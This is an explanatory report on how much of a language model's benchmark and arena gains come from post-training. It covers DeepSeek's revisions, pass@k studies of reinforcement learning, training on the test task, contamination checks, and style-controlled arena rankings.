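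DeepSeek credited post-training with V3.1's improvement in using tools and working as an agent. V3.1 scored 66.0% on SWE-bench Verified, against 42.0% for the original V3. Post-training may be the main cause, but the published scores aren't enough to confirm it, because the extra mid-training could have taught the model to handle long programs and DeepSeek may have tested the two models with different scaffolds.

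DeepSeek made an earlier release, V2.5, in September 2024 by combining its general chat model and its coding model. V2.5's win rate on Arena-Hard, an automated test of answers to difficult prompts, was 76.3%, up from 68.3% for the chat model. Some of that improvement may have come from the coding model's training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a new round of post-training on one base.

Software outside the network can also improve results. In May 2024 DeepSeek revised V2 and reported that the share of the model's answers in valid JSON, a format that other programs can read, rose from 78% to 85% on an internal test. Adding regular expressions, rules for matching patterns in text, raised the share another 12 points to 97%. A developer who reported only the 78% and 97% figures would give the impression that training had produced the whole 19-point gain.

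An open base also allows two organisations to post-train the same network independently. Meta made its Llama 3.1 Instruct models from the Llama 3.1 base models, and the Allen Institute for AI later made its Tülu 3 models from the same bases. Readers can therefore be more certain that pretraining was the same than they can with most commercial revisions. But the difference in scores reflects the difference between the two teams' methods. It could be close to zero even if both teams had improved the base greatly, and it doesn't show how much either team could still improve its own model. The Allen Institute also had the advantage of knowing Meta's results.

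### Gains by kind of task

The table below lists the gains from DeepSeek's revisions. DeepSeek has stated that V4-Flash kept its base, and according to the copied announcement, V3 did too. The versions of V2, V2.5 and R1 probably also shared a base, given the model names and the short intervals between releases, but the change log doesn't confirm it. The AA-Omniscience result comes from Artificial Analysis, and the others come from DeepSeek. The last column gives the share of the older version's failures that the revision removed.

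| Kind of task | Test | Revision | Before | After | Change in points | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | AA-Omniscience accuracy | V4-Flash, July 2026 | 37% | 37% | 0 | 0% |
| Knowledge with reasoning | MMLU-Pro | V3, March 2025 | 75.9% | 81.2% | +5.3 | 22% |
| Knowledge with reasoning | GPQA | V3, March 2025 | 59.1% | 68.4% | +9.3 | 23% |
| Knowledge with reasoning | GPQA | R1, May 2025 | 71.5% | 81.0% | +9.5 | 33% |
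| Mathematics | MATH | V2, June 2024 | 55.0% | 71.0% | +16.0 | 36% |
| Mathematics | MATH-500 | V2.5, December 2024 | 74.8% | 82.8% | +8.0 | 32% |
| Mathematics | AIME | V3, March 2025 | 39.6% | 59.4% | +19.8 | 33% |
| Mathematics | AIME 2025 | R1, May 2025 | 70.0% | 87.5% | +17.5 | 58% |
| Coding | HumanEval | V2, June 2024 | 79.9% | 84.8% | +4.9 | 24% |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench | V2.5, December 2024 | 29.2% | 34.4% | +5.2 | 7% |
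| Coding | LiveCodeBench | V3, March 2025 | 39.2% | 49.2% | +10.0 | 16% |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench | R1, May 2025 | 63.5% | 73.3% | +9.8 | 27% |
| Coding | Aider | R1, May 2025 | 57.0% | 71.6% | +14.6 | 34% |
| Working as an agent | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | V4-Flash, July 2026 | 61.8% | 82.7% | +20.9 | 55% |
| Working as an agent | NL2Repo | V4-Flash, July 2026 | 39.4% | 54.2% | +14.8 | 24% |
| Following instructions | IFEval | V2, May 2024 | 63.9% | 77.6% | +13.7 | 38% |

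Scores rose less on knowledge tests than on mathematics and agent tests, but the gap between knowledge and coding is small. The mathematics gains average about 15 points and the two agent gains about 18. The five coding gains average about nine, roughly the same as the two gains on GPQA. In the March 2025 revision of V3, the MMLU-Pro score rose by half as many points as the LiveCodeBench score, but the revision removed a larger share of the failures on MMLU-Pro.

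Many questions on GPQA and MMLU-Pro require calculation or several steps of argument, so a model can improve on them by reasoning better about facts it already has. Scores did not improve on the one test that mostly measures recall. We would expect this if post-training improves the use of knowledge much more than it adds knowledge, but the evidence comes from one revision of one model.

DeepSeek also chose which results to list, and described several as significant improvements. Tests whose scores hardly changed are probably missing. If those included knowledge tests, the true gap between the gains on knowledge and on other tasks is wider than it appears in the table. Anthropic's two Claude 3.5 Sonnet releases showed a similar contrast between MMLU Pro and SWE-bench Verified.

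## Working out what a benchmark gain consists of

Even if post-training produced the whole of DeepSeek-V3's 19.8-point gain on the AIME, the score alone doesn't show what changed in the model. There are three main possibilities:

- **New ability.** The revised model solves problems that the old one could not solve in any realistic number of attempts.
- **Elicitation.** The old model could already solve the problems but seldom did, and the revision made success more likely.
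- **Test preparation.** The revised model has practised this kind of test, or has seen the questions themselves, so its score rose by more than its general skill.

A single benchmark gain can combine elicitation of existing ability, preparation for the test and leaked answers. Letting the old model try each problem many times helps to separate elicitation from new ability. Giving both models the same practice before the test shows how much of the gain came from preparation, and testing them on questions written after both releases shows whether leaked answers contributed.

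### How pass@k works

For a single problem, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this chance over its problems.

The average doesn't show how p varies between problems, so the ranking of two models can reverse as k grows. Suppose a benchmark has ten problems and the base model has a 10% chance of solving each one. After reinforcement learning, the model has an 80% chance on six and no chance on the other four.

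| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 48% |
| 4 | 34% | 60% |
| 10 | 65% | 60% |
| 100 | 100% | 60% |

The trained model is nearly five times as likely to be right on the first attempt, but it can no longer solve four of the problems at all.

In practice nobody knows p, so testers collect n answers to each problem, count the c correct ones, and estimate

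pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If one answer in ten is correct, pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 50%.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if not. They compared open models before and after this training. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on six mathematics benchmarks, and other Qwen and DeepSeek models on programming and visual problems. Both versions of each model got the same prompt, with no worked examples, and up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

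The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models caught up as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. On the 2024 AIME, two trained models known for strong results scored nearly 30 points higher than their base models at first, but eventually scored lower as k increased.

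Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on competition math problems from Omni-MATH and tested it at several stages. The Omni-MATH scores below are for 821 problems they kept out of training.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
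| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the change in pass@256 alongside pass@1. After 450 steps on Omni-MATH, pass@1 had risen by 18.1 points, but pass@256 had fallen by 5.2.

The claim that base models "consistently" score higher at large k is a little too strong for these figures. On MATH500, the model trained for 150 steps was still one point ahead of the base at k = 256, a difference of five problems. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms, and all six gave a lead there of between 0.2 and 1.2 points. But the first-attempt lead on the same problems was about 40 points, so nearly all of it came from problems the base model could already solve within 256 attempts.

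In both mathematics and programming, the starting model also solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. A trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and its base solved 23, including all 19 of those. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model solved all but one of those.

The trained model loses coverage partly because its answers are less varied. When Yue and colleagues raised its temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

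*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines problems that reinforcement learning appeared to fix. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 29 school mathematics problems wrong when it always chose its most likely next token, but answered them correctly after training. The base model could already solve all 29 at least once when given 64 random attempts at each, and its average success rate on a single attempt was 23.5%.

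### The objection about lucky guesses

A correct final answer doesn't prove that the working was sound, and more attempts give a model more chances to guess. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A high pass@1024 on the AIME may therefore be very weak evidence that a model can solve the problems.

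Yue and colleagues anticipated this and checked the working by hand. Among the school mathematics problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 of 25 had at least one answer with correct working. So did five of six of the hardest AIME problems, after they removed problems that looked easy to guess and set aside one unclear case. The programming results support them more strongly, because the curves crossed there too and a program that passes every unit test is very unlikely to be a guess.

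Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked the models' written working on a much larger scale. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the working, or chain of thought, are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model kept a clear lead in CoT-Pass@K on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024.

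Wen and colleagues also explain how rewards for answers alone could improve the working. The training method compares each answer with others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If sound working leads to the right answer more often than unsound working, it has a positive advantage on average, so training makes it more common.

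Their evidence has limits, most of which they acknowledge. There was far too much working for people to read, so they used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge it, had the model check each answer several times, and inspected some of its verdicts. A judge that writes long reasoning itself might mark terse but valid working as incomplete. The advantage was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding only answers is not enough to make a model's written reasoning checkable, or to make its answer depend on that reasoning.

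Even so, the objection weakens the case against new ability in mathematics. It doesn't explain the programming results.

### Training for longer, and in stages

The formula for the advantage also shows why this training might fail to create new abilities. If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the group average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems most in need of a new way of reasoning therefore provide no signal to learn from. One way to avoid this is a curriculum, which orders training from easier to harder problems.

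*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tests the idea on artificial families of problems designed to require a strategy new to the model. A model trained in stages reached a 100% success rate on one such family. The paper also cites ProRL, which prolonged reinforcement learning and reported new abilities on puzzles where the base model did badly. Wen and colleagues mention AceReason-Nemotron, whose developers found significant gains in pass@k up to k = 1,024 and a persistent lead on recent programming problems, where guessing is hard.

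Longer training can't be the whole explanation, because more steps made coverage worse in the experiment by Yue and colleagues, which used training data from one kind of mathematics. The ProRL developers suspected that earlier experiments had used too narrow a range of problems and had stopped before the model began to explore. That seems plausible, but an artificial puzzle on which the base model scores almost zero also leaves much more room for a new ability than school mathematics does.

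On current evidence, short reinforcement learning on familiar problems seems mostly to make existing abilities more reliable, while longer or staged training seems able to add some that the base model lacks. Most of the published experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters. These experiments are weak evidence about the much longer training that large developers now give their models.

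Yue and colleagues got a different result for distillation. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers stayed well above its base at every k they tested, which they attribute to reasoning patterns the model learned from R1.

### The elicitation view, and the case for reliability

Nathan Lambert, a post-training researcher, defends the elicitation view in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, writing that "all we are doing is extracting and amplifying valuable behaviors in the base model." He compares the base model to the chassis and engine a Formula 1 team starts the season with. The team then spends the year on aerodynamics, and the best teams gain more during a season than from one chassis to the next.

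Lambert's example is OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between versions with most of its pretraining unchanged. But he counts mid-training as post-training, so the gain may not come entirely from the later stages. He also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said that post-training accounted for most of the improvements in Claude 3.6 and 3.7. Since 3.6 was a common nickname for the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Amodei's statement adds some support to the assumption that the two Sonnets share a base.

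Narayanan and Kapoor's view of GPT-4 resembles an older idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, that post-training mainly teaches a model a format for using what it learned in pretraining. Lambert rejects the word "superficial" because reinforcement learning on mathematics can teach a base model to write out its reasoning at length, which then raises its scores on many other reasoning tests.

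Schulman told Patel that a model fine-tuned only on English conversations will usually behave as a good assistant in Spanish too. This suits the elicitation view, because the fine-tuning can hardly have taught the model Spanish. METR's raw GPT-4 base model, which did so badly as an agent, may also have had ability that needed drawing out.

The rival view is that post-training teaches particular skills. Its supporters can point to OpenMathInstruct 2, where mathematics scores kept rising as the training set grew to 14.3 million examples. Lambert replies that most of the gain came early, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can do better. He accepts that post-training can teach new skills, and that it is hard to know whether a skill is entirely new or was somewhere in the pretraining data. This uncertainty makes the elicitation view difficult to refute.

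There is also a good argument that the distinction matters less than it seems. Someone who asks a model for a diagnosis gets one answer. If the model would have been right once in 256 attempts, the user has no way to pick out that attempt. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's reasoning, not to judge its practical use.

Reliability matters even more in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time, and can't recover from mistakes, will finish a 20-step task 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish 82% of the time. Post-training that only made each step more reliable would have turned an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, which is in effect a new capability for the person using it.

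*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) formalizes the argument. As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of problems that a model has any chance of solving. The paper proposes an alternative, Cover@τ, which is the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ. In the ten-problem example, the base model covers every problem at τ = 5% and none at τ = 50%, while the trained model covers six at both levels. Someone with an automatic checker and plenty of computing power may care about coverage at 5%, but most users will care about coverage at 50%.

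### Training on the test task

A model can also gain points through training that prepares it for a kind of test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. It includes adding question-and-answer data to pretraining, or choosing training data by how much it raises benchmark scores. They regard the practice as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but it makes comparisons misleading when one model has had more of this training than another.

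They tested 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics). To compare models of different sizes, they fitted

accuracy = chance level + α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN

where C is pretraining compute, cₑ is the point at which models start to beat chance, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. θ is then the newer models' advantage at equal compute. They next fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 worked mathematics problems for GSM8K, and measured the gap again.

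| Groups compared | Test | Gap before shared training | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| Newer and older models | GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models with and without extra practice | MMLU | 8.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Older models with and without extra practice | GSM8K | 22.3 points | 0.6 points |

The lower two rows are a check on the method. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave some older models practice, which created a gap much like the real one. Giving all the models the same training removed it.

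These models had different bases, so the experiment is about pretraining recipes. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, applied the same idea to post-training. They trained each model with reinforcement learning, first on a single solved example and then on the benchmark's questions without their answers, where they rewarded whichever answer the model gave most often. According to the published scores, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra post-training beat their base by 27 points on average. After all the models received the same training, the gap almost vanished, although a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept its lead.

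Part of that 27-point gap may have come from test conditions, because Wang and Heckel took the initial scores from several papers. Equal scores after preparation show that the earlier gain was easy to reproduce from the base model, but they don't prove that it was only familiarity with the test, because this kind of preparation may itself elicit or teach mathematics, as may 600,000 worked problems. On MATH500, the choice of fine-tuning data alone moved one model's score by more than 16 points, so it makes sense to try several data sets when using supervised practice as the correction.

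Outsiders can rarely fine-tune both versions of a closed model in the same way, but they can change the format of the questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this with ARC and HellaSwag, two tests on which a model normally gets credit for assigning the highest probability to the text of the right answer. In that format, the gap between newer and older models was 0.1 points on ARC and 1.2 on HellaSwag. When the same questions were rewritten as lettered multiple choice, the gaps were 12.0 and 11.4 points, evidently because the newer models had become better at multiple choice rather than at the subject matter.

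### Leaked questions and new ones

Contamination is a different problem, in which the test questions themselves leak into training. Practice at a type of test helps with every question of that type, while a leak helps mainly with the leaked questions. Leaks don't easily explain the ARC and HellaSwag results, because a model that had memorised the answers should have done well in both formats.

As with the two Sonnets, the main worry for a same-base revision is that test items leaked into the later post-training data. Developers can check for this directly. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes comparing all 1,535 tasks in a training set with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks to check for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning.

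Leaked benchmark questions are hard to detect without access to the training data. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (2024) reports an experiment in which researchers trained a Llama 2 model on 500 MMLU questions and then tried to distinguish them from 500 others. Their method was right 51.4% of the time after one pass through the questions, barely better than chance, and 80.3% of the time after ten. A negative result from such a test is therefore weak evidence that no questions leaked.

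New questions don't need to be checked for contamination, since a model can't have trained on a question that didn't exist yet. This is why Wen and colleagues give special weight to the 2025 AIME, which was held after Qwen2.5's training data ended. The lead in sound working was especially clear there.

However, the questions have to be newer than both releases to rule out a leak. The 2025 AIME took place in February, between DeepSeek's release of the original R1 in January and its revision in May. Only the revision could have been trained on the problems, so a leak could have contributed to its higher score. The 2026 AIME would be new to both.

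A new set of questions may be harder or easier than the old one, so comparing gains is more useful than comparing scores. If a revision gained 15 points on the old questions and 14 on the new ones, a leak probably contributed little. If it gained only 3 on the new ones, a leak is a serious possibility, provided there are enough questions to rule out chance. New questions in the same format won't reveal gains from practice at that format, which need the separate check above.

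### A procedure for reading a gain

These steps assume that both releases have already had the same prompts, scaffold and token limit.

1. Test both on questions written after the later release. If the gain disappears on questions of similar difficulty, suspect contamination.
2. If the gain survives, change the format of the questions, or give both models the same practice. If it now mostly disappears, the evidence favours test preparation, though the practice may also have taught the older model something.
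3. If the gain survives again, give both models many attempts, say 256 per problem, and check the working behind rare successes. If the older release catches up, the revision mainly improved reliability. If it overtakes, the revision also lost some abilities.
4. If the newer release repeatedly solves problems that the older one never does, this supports a new ability. It isn't proof, because a model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1%. Try more attempts and better prompts on those problems before concluding that the older release couldn't solve them.

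## Correcting arena scores for style

The previous section's checks on benchmark gains require an answer key, which arena votes don't have. A revision can therefore raise its arena score by giving better answers or by presenting equally good ones more attractively. Same-base revisions are especially open to this problem because post-training can easily change the length and formatting of a model's answers. Style control is an attempt to estimate how much of an arena score comes from presentation.

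### What people reward

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested people's preferences with deliberately flawed answers. They had GPT-4 write 12 kinds of answer to each of 40 general questions, varying the length, factual accuracy and quality of the English, and edited the answers by hand where necessary. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress.

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 workers compared the answers in pairs. Twenty people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged a sample of the same pairs. Some of the resulting Elo ratings are below.

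| Kind of answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error, about 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

Among the crowd workers, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points, while adding about three major errors lowered it by only 66. Among the experts, halving the length lowered the rating by 133 points and adding the errors lowered it by 270. The ratings imply that a long answer with major errors would win 58% of the crowd workers' votes against a short correct one, but only 31% of the experts'.

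The experts judged only 200 pairs, about 33 for each kind of answer, so their ratings are imprecise. A 50-word answer also has less room for advice than a 100-word one, so some of the preference for length may have been a preference for content. The crowd workers judged answers to other people's questions. Arena visitors write their own prompts and may care more about whether the answer is right, so the effect of length could be smaller in the arena.

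In a personal analysis of arena votes, Liu (2026) tried to predict the winner from 11 simple features of wording and layout, such as word count and the amount of bold text. Across 98,000 votes, the prediction ranked a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Between models with similar overall win rates, the figure was 58.5%, while a prediction based on which models were competing scored 53%.

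Liu's result suggests that presentation matters relatively more when two models are close, as successive releases often are. But Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched is too strong, because 58.5% is a weak prediction. Liu also selected pairs of models with similar win rates, so the identity of the models was bound to predict little.

### What AI judges reward

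Many automated tests use an AI model as the judge instead of a person, including Arena-Hard, on which DeepSeek reported the improvement in V2.5. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues asked AI judges for an overall verdict on each answer and for separate ratings of correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Across the models they compared, the style ratings had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall scores, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. But the same judge gave both the verdicts and the ratings, so its style ratings may simply reflect its overall verdicts.

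In a second experiment, which gives more direct evidence, Feuer and colleagues altered the highest-scoring model's answers in one respect and had an AI judge score them again.

| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording, with no unusual words | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The comparison is not entirely fair, because one wrong fact changes a response less than a new tone throughout does. Even so, an assistant that is consistently wrong about something important should lose more than 13% of its score.

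Feuer and colleagues also combined 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, all with known answers. The AI judges' preferences did not correlate with the results. An AI judge's preference for a revised model is therefore poor evidence that the model has become more accurate or safer.

These findings don't apply directly to human voters. Feuer and colleagues compared rankings of eight leading models and found that human votes on Chatbot Arena correlated at 0.65 and 0.68 with two collections of conventional benchmarks, while Arena-Hard's AI judge correlated at only 0.51 and 0.40. Eight models are too few to measure these correlations precisely, but the comparison gives no reason to think that human voters are as insensitive to substance as AI judges.

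### The regression step by step

LMSYS introduced style control for human votes in August 2024. Its *Does style matter?* describes a regression that estimates the effect of style and the strength of each model at the same time.

1. For each vote, count the tokens, headers, list items and pieces of bold text in both answers.
2. For each of these features, divide the difference between the answers by their sum: d = (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B). Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give d = 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, although the difference is 20 tokens in both cases.
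3. Normalize each d, which gives z.
4. Find the model strengths β and the style coefficients γ that best fit all the votes together:

ln(odds that A wins) = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

This is the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit with the γ terms added. The difference β_A − β_B now determines the odds for two answers that don't differ in the four features, and the β values become the style-controlled arena scores.

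LMSYS does not define "normalize" in its post, but the meaning of the coefficients depends on the unit. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows Arena's method for its own leaderboard. It standardizes each d over all the votes, so that z = 1 means a difference of one standard deviation, and lists LMSYS's coefficients in the same unit. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) describes LMSYS's features in the same way.

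| Feature | Coefficient | Equivalent in arena points | Coefficient if length is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | – |
| List items | 0.031 | 5 | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 4 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 | 0.056 |

Multiplying a coefficient by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, converts it to arena points. The length coefficient of 0.249 equals about 43 points. It multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.249 ≈ 1.28, which raises the chance of winning an even match from 50% to about 56%.

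LMSYS doesn't say in the post how much longer an answer has to be to differ by one standard deviation. If the standard deviation of d were a third, for example, an answer twice as long as the other would get the 43 points.

Suppose a revision wins 60% of its votes against the older version, a lead of 70 points. If its answers are always one standard deviation longer and have the same formatting, the regression attributes 43 of those points to length. The style-controlled lead is 27 points, which corresponds to 54% of the votes.

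Much of the apparent effect of formatting overlaps with the effect of length. The coefficient for lists is 0.111 in a regression on formatting alone and 0.031 when length is added. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so votes alone can't cleanly separate the appeal of lists from that of length. Of the four coefficients, only the one for length is large, but the small formatting coefficients don't prove that voters hardly notice formatting.

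### How the ranking changed

Before the correction, five models shared 6th place. Their ranks after it ran from 4th to 18th, as the first five rows show.

| Model | Uncorrected | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, August 2024 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
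| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Correcting for formatting alone moved GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Opus further than correcting for length alone, even though length has the largest coefficient. The effect on a model depends on both the coefficient and how much its answers usually differ from its opponents'. So a feature with a small average effect can matter a good deal to a model that uses it unusually often or rarely.

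When LMSYS corrected for style on a set of harder prompts, GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for 1st. LMSYS began its post by asking why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude ranked lower than people's experience suggested. The corrected ranking fits that experience better, but this isn't independent evidence that the method works, because the same experience led LMSYS to look for a correction.

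### Adding tone and emoji

In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the regression to emoji and tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate the tone of the model's side of each conversation on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The coefficient for length was 0.238, close to the 2024 figure, and those for the new features were much smaller.

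| Feature | With length and formatting included | Tone and emoji only |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Number of emoji | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |

If these coefficients use the same unit as the original four, a very positive tone adds about 5 points and a neutral one subtracts about 4. Emoji make almost no difference once the regression includes tone.

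The apparent effect of tone is larger in the uncorrected win rates. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, but the answers also differ in length, formatting and quality, so tone probably explains only a small part of those margins. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to users who asked the model to make fun of them.

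Correcting for tone and emoji as well as style lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7's. Chen and colleagues planned to extend this correction, called sentiment control, to every category of the leaderboard. Huang and colleagues modelled their own correction on Arena's and included only the original four features, which suggests that Arena's standard scores still don't correct for tone.

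### What leaderboards show now

Arena has shown style-controlled scores by default since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. The company still calculates them by adding features to the Bradley-Terry model, according to its *FAQ*. Compar:IA, a leaderboard run by the French government, also corrects for style by default. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and the time an answer takes to load.

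Anyone comparing two releases therefore has to check that both scores use the same setting. GPT-4's scores from 2023 and early 2024 predate style control, so comparing them with Arena's current default scores would mix uncorrected ratings with corrected ones.

LMArena has published the code behind its style-controlled leaderboards, and outsiders can run it on the votes the company releases. For example, they could use the answers and votes from 2023 to estimate how much shorter answers contributed to the lower arena score of GPT-4's June version.

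In July 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues found that turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st on Compar:IA and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the corrected order more believable, but the researchers point out that this belief comes from other rankings and prior expectations.

### Whether corrected scores measure ability better

Zilinskas and colleagues tested style correction on 137,293 French votes from Compar:IA. They made one ranking that corrected for formatting only, and another that also corrected for length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. Neither ranking uses exactly the same correction as LMSYS, which corrects for formatting and length. The fuller correction moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places.

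They then compared all three rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. For the 38 models with both kinds of score, the correlation was 0.72 for the uncorrected ranking, 0.70 after correcting for formatting and 0.64 after the fuller correction. The formatting correction also lowered the correlation with each of six individual benchmarks. None of these drops is large enough to rule out chance, so the results don't show that correction makes a ranking worse, but they also don't support the assumption that a corrected ranking measures ability better.

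LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational, which is the main reason to doubt the correction. The regression shows which features winning answers have, but not what would happen if those features changed and the content stayed the same. For example, a revision may teach a model to write out its reasoning, which makes its answers longer and more often correct. If voters prefer the correct answers, longer answers will win more often, and the length coefficient will include part of that success. The correction will then subtract a real improvement. Style control could penalise changes like the longer working that may have helped DeepSeek-V3-0324 on the AIME.

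A single coefficient also can't show how the effect of style varies between situations. On Compar:IA, an increase of one standard deviation in length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% when answers were short, but by only 6.3% when they were long. The effect of bold text ranged from a 38.9% increase in the odds on requests for advice to an 11.8% decrease on translations, although the estimate for translations could be due to chance. Bold text mattered much less in conversations with several turns, perhaps because voters had more information by then. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so other differences between shorter and longer conversations could also explain this.

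### Style control on models with the same base

Huang and colleagues' experiment comes closer than an ordinary leaderboard to comparing revisions of the same base model. Ten AI agents each spent up to six days post-training the same open base model from NVIDIA, and visitors to a blind arena compared the results. The arena also included NVIDIA's own assistant version of that base as a reference. Without style control, NVIDIA's version scored 1182 and the agents' best model scored 1161. With style control, the scores were 1095 and 1094. By this estimate, length and formatting accounted for almost all of the lead.

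The agents then received the votes on their own models and had three more days for training. In the second round, NVIDIA's version faced the model trained by GPT-6 Astra, which had been the best of the agents' models in the first round. Voters clearly preferred NVIDIA's version, which won 39 of the 65 direct contests and lost 18. The style-controlled scores were still almost level, at 1061 and 1054, so by this measure the two models differed little except in style.

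Another agent's model shows how hard it is to remove the effect of length. Between the two rounds, the style-controlled gap between the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and NVIDIA's better-scoring version narrowed from 207 points to 35, while the median answer from DeepSeek's model grew from 61 tokens to 508. The longer answers may have been more useful, or the correction may have been too small for a model that had previously written far less than voters wanted.

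The coefficients themselves were unstable. They come from 795 votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second.

| Feature | LMSYS, 2024 | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

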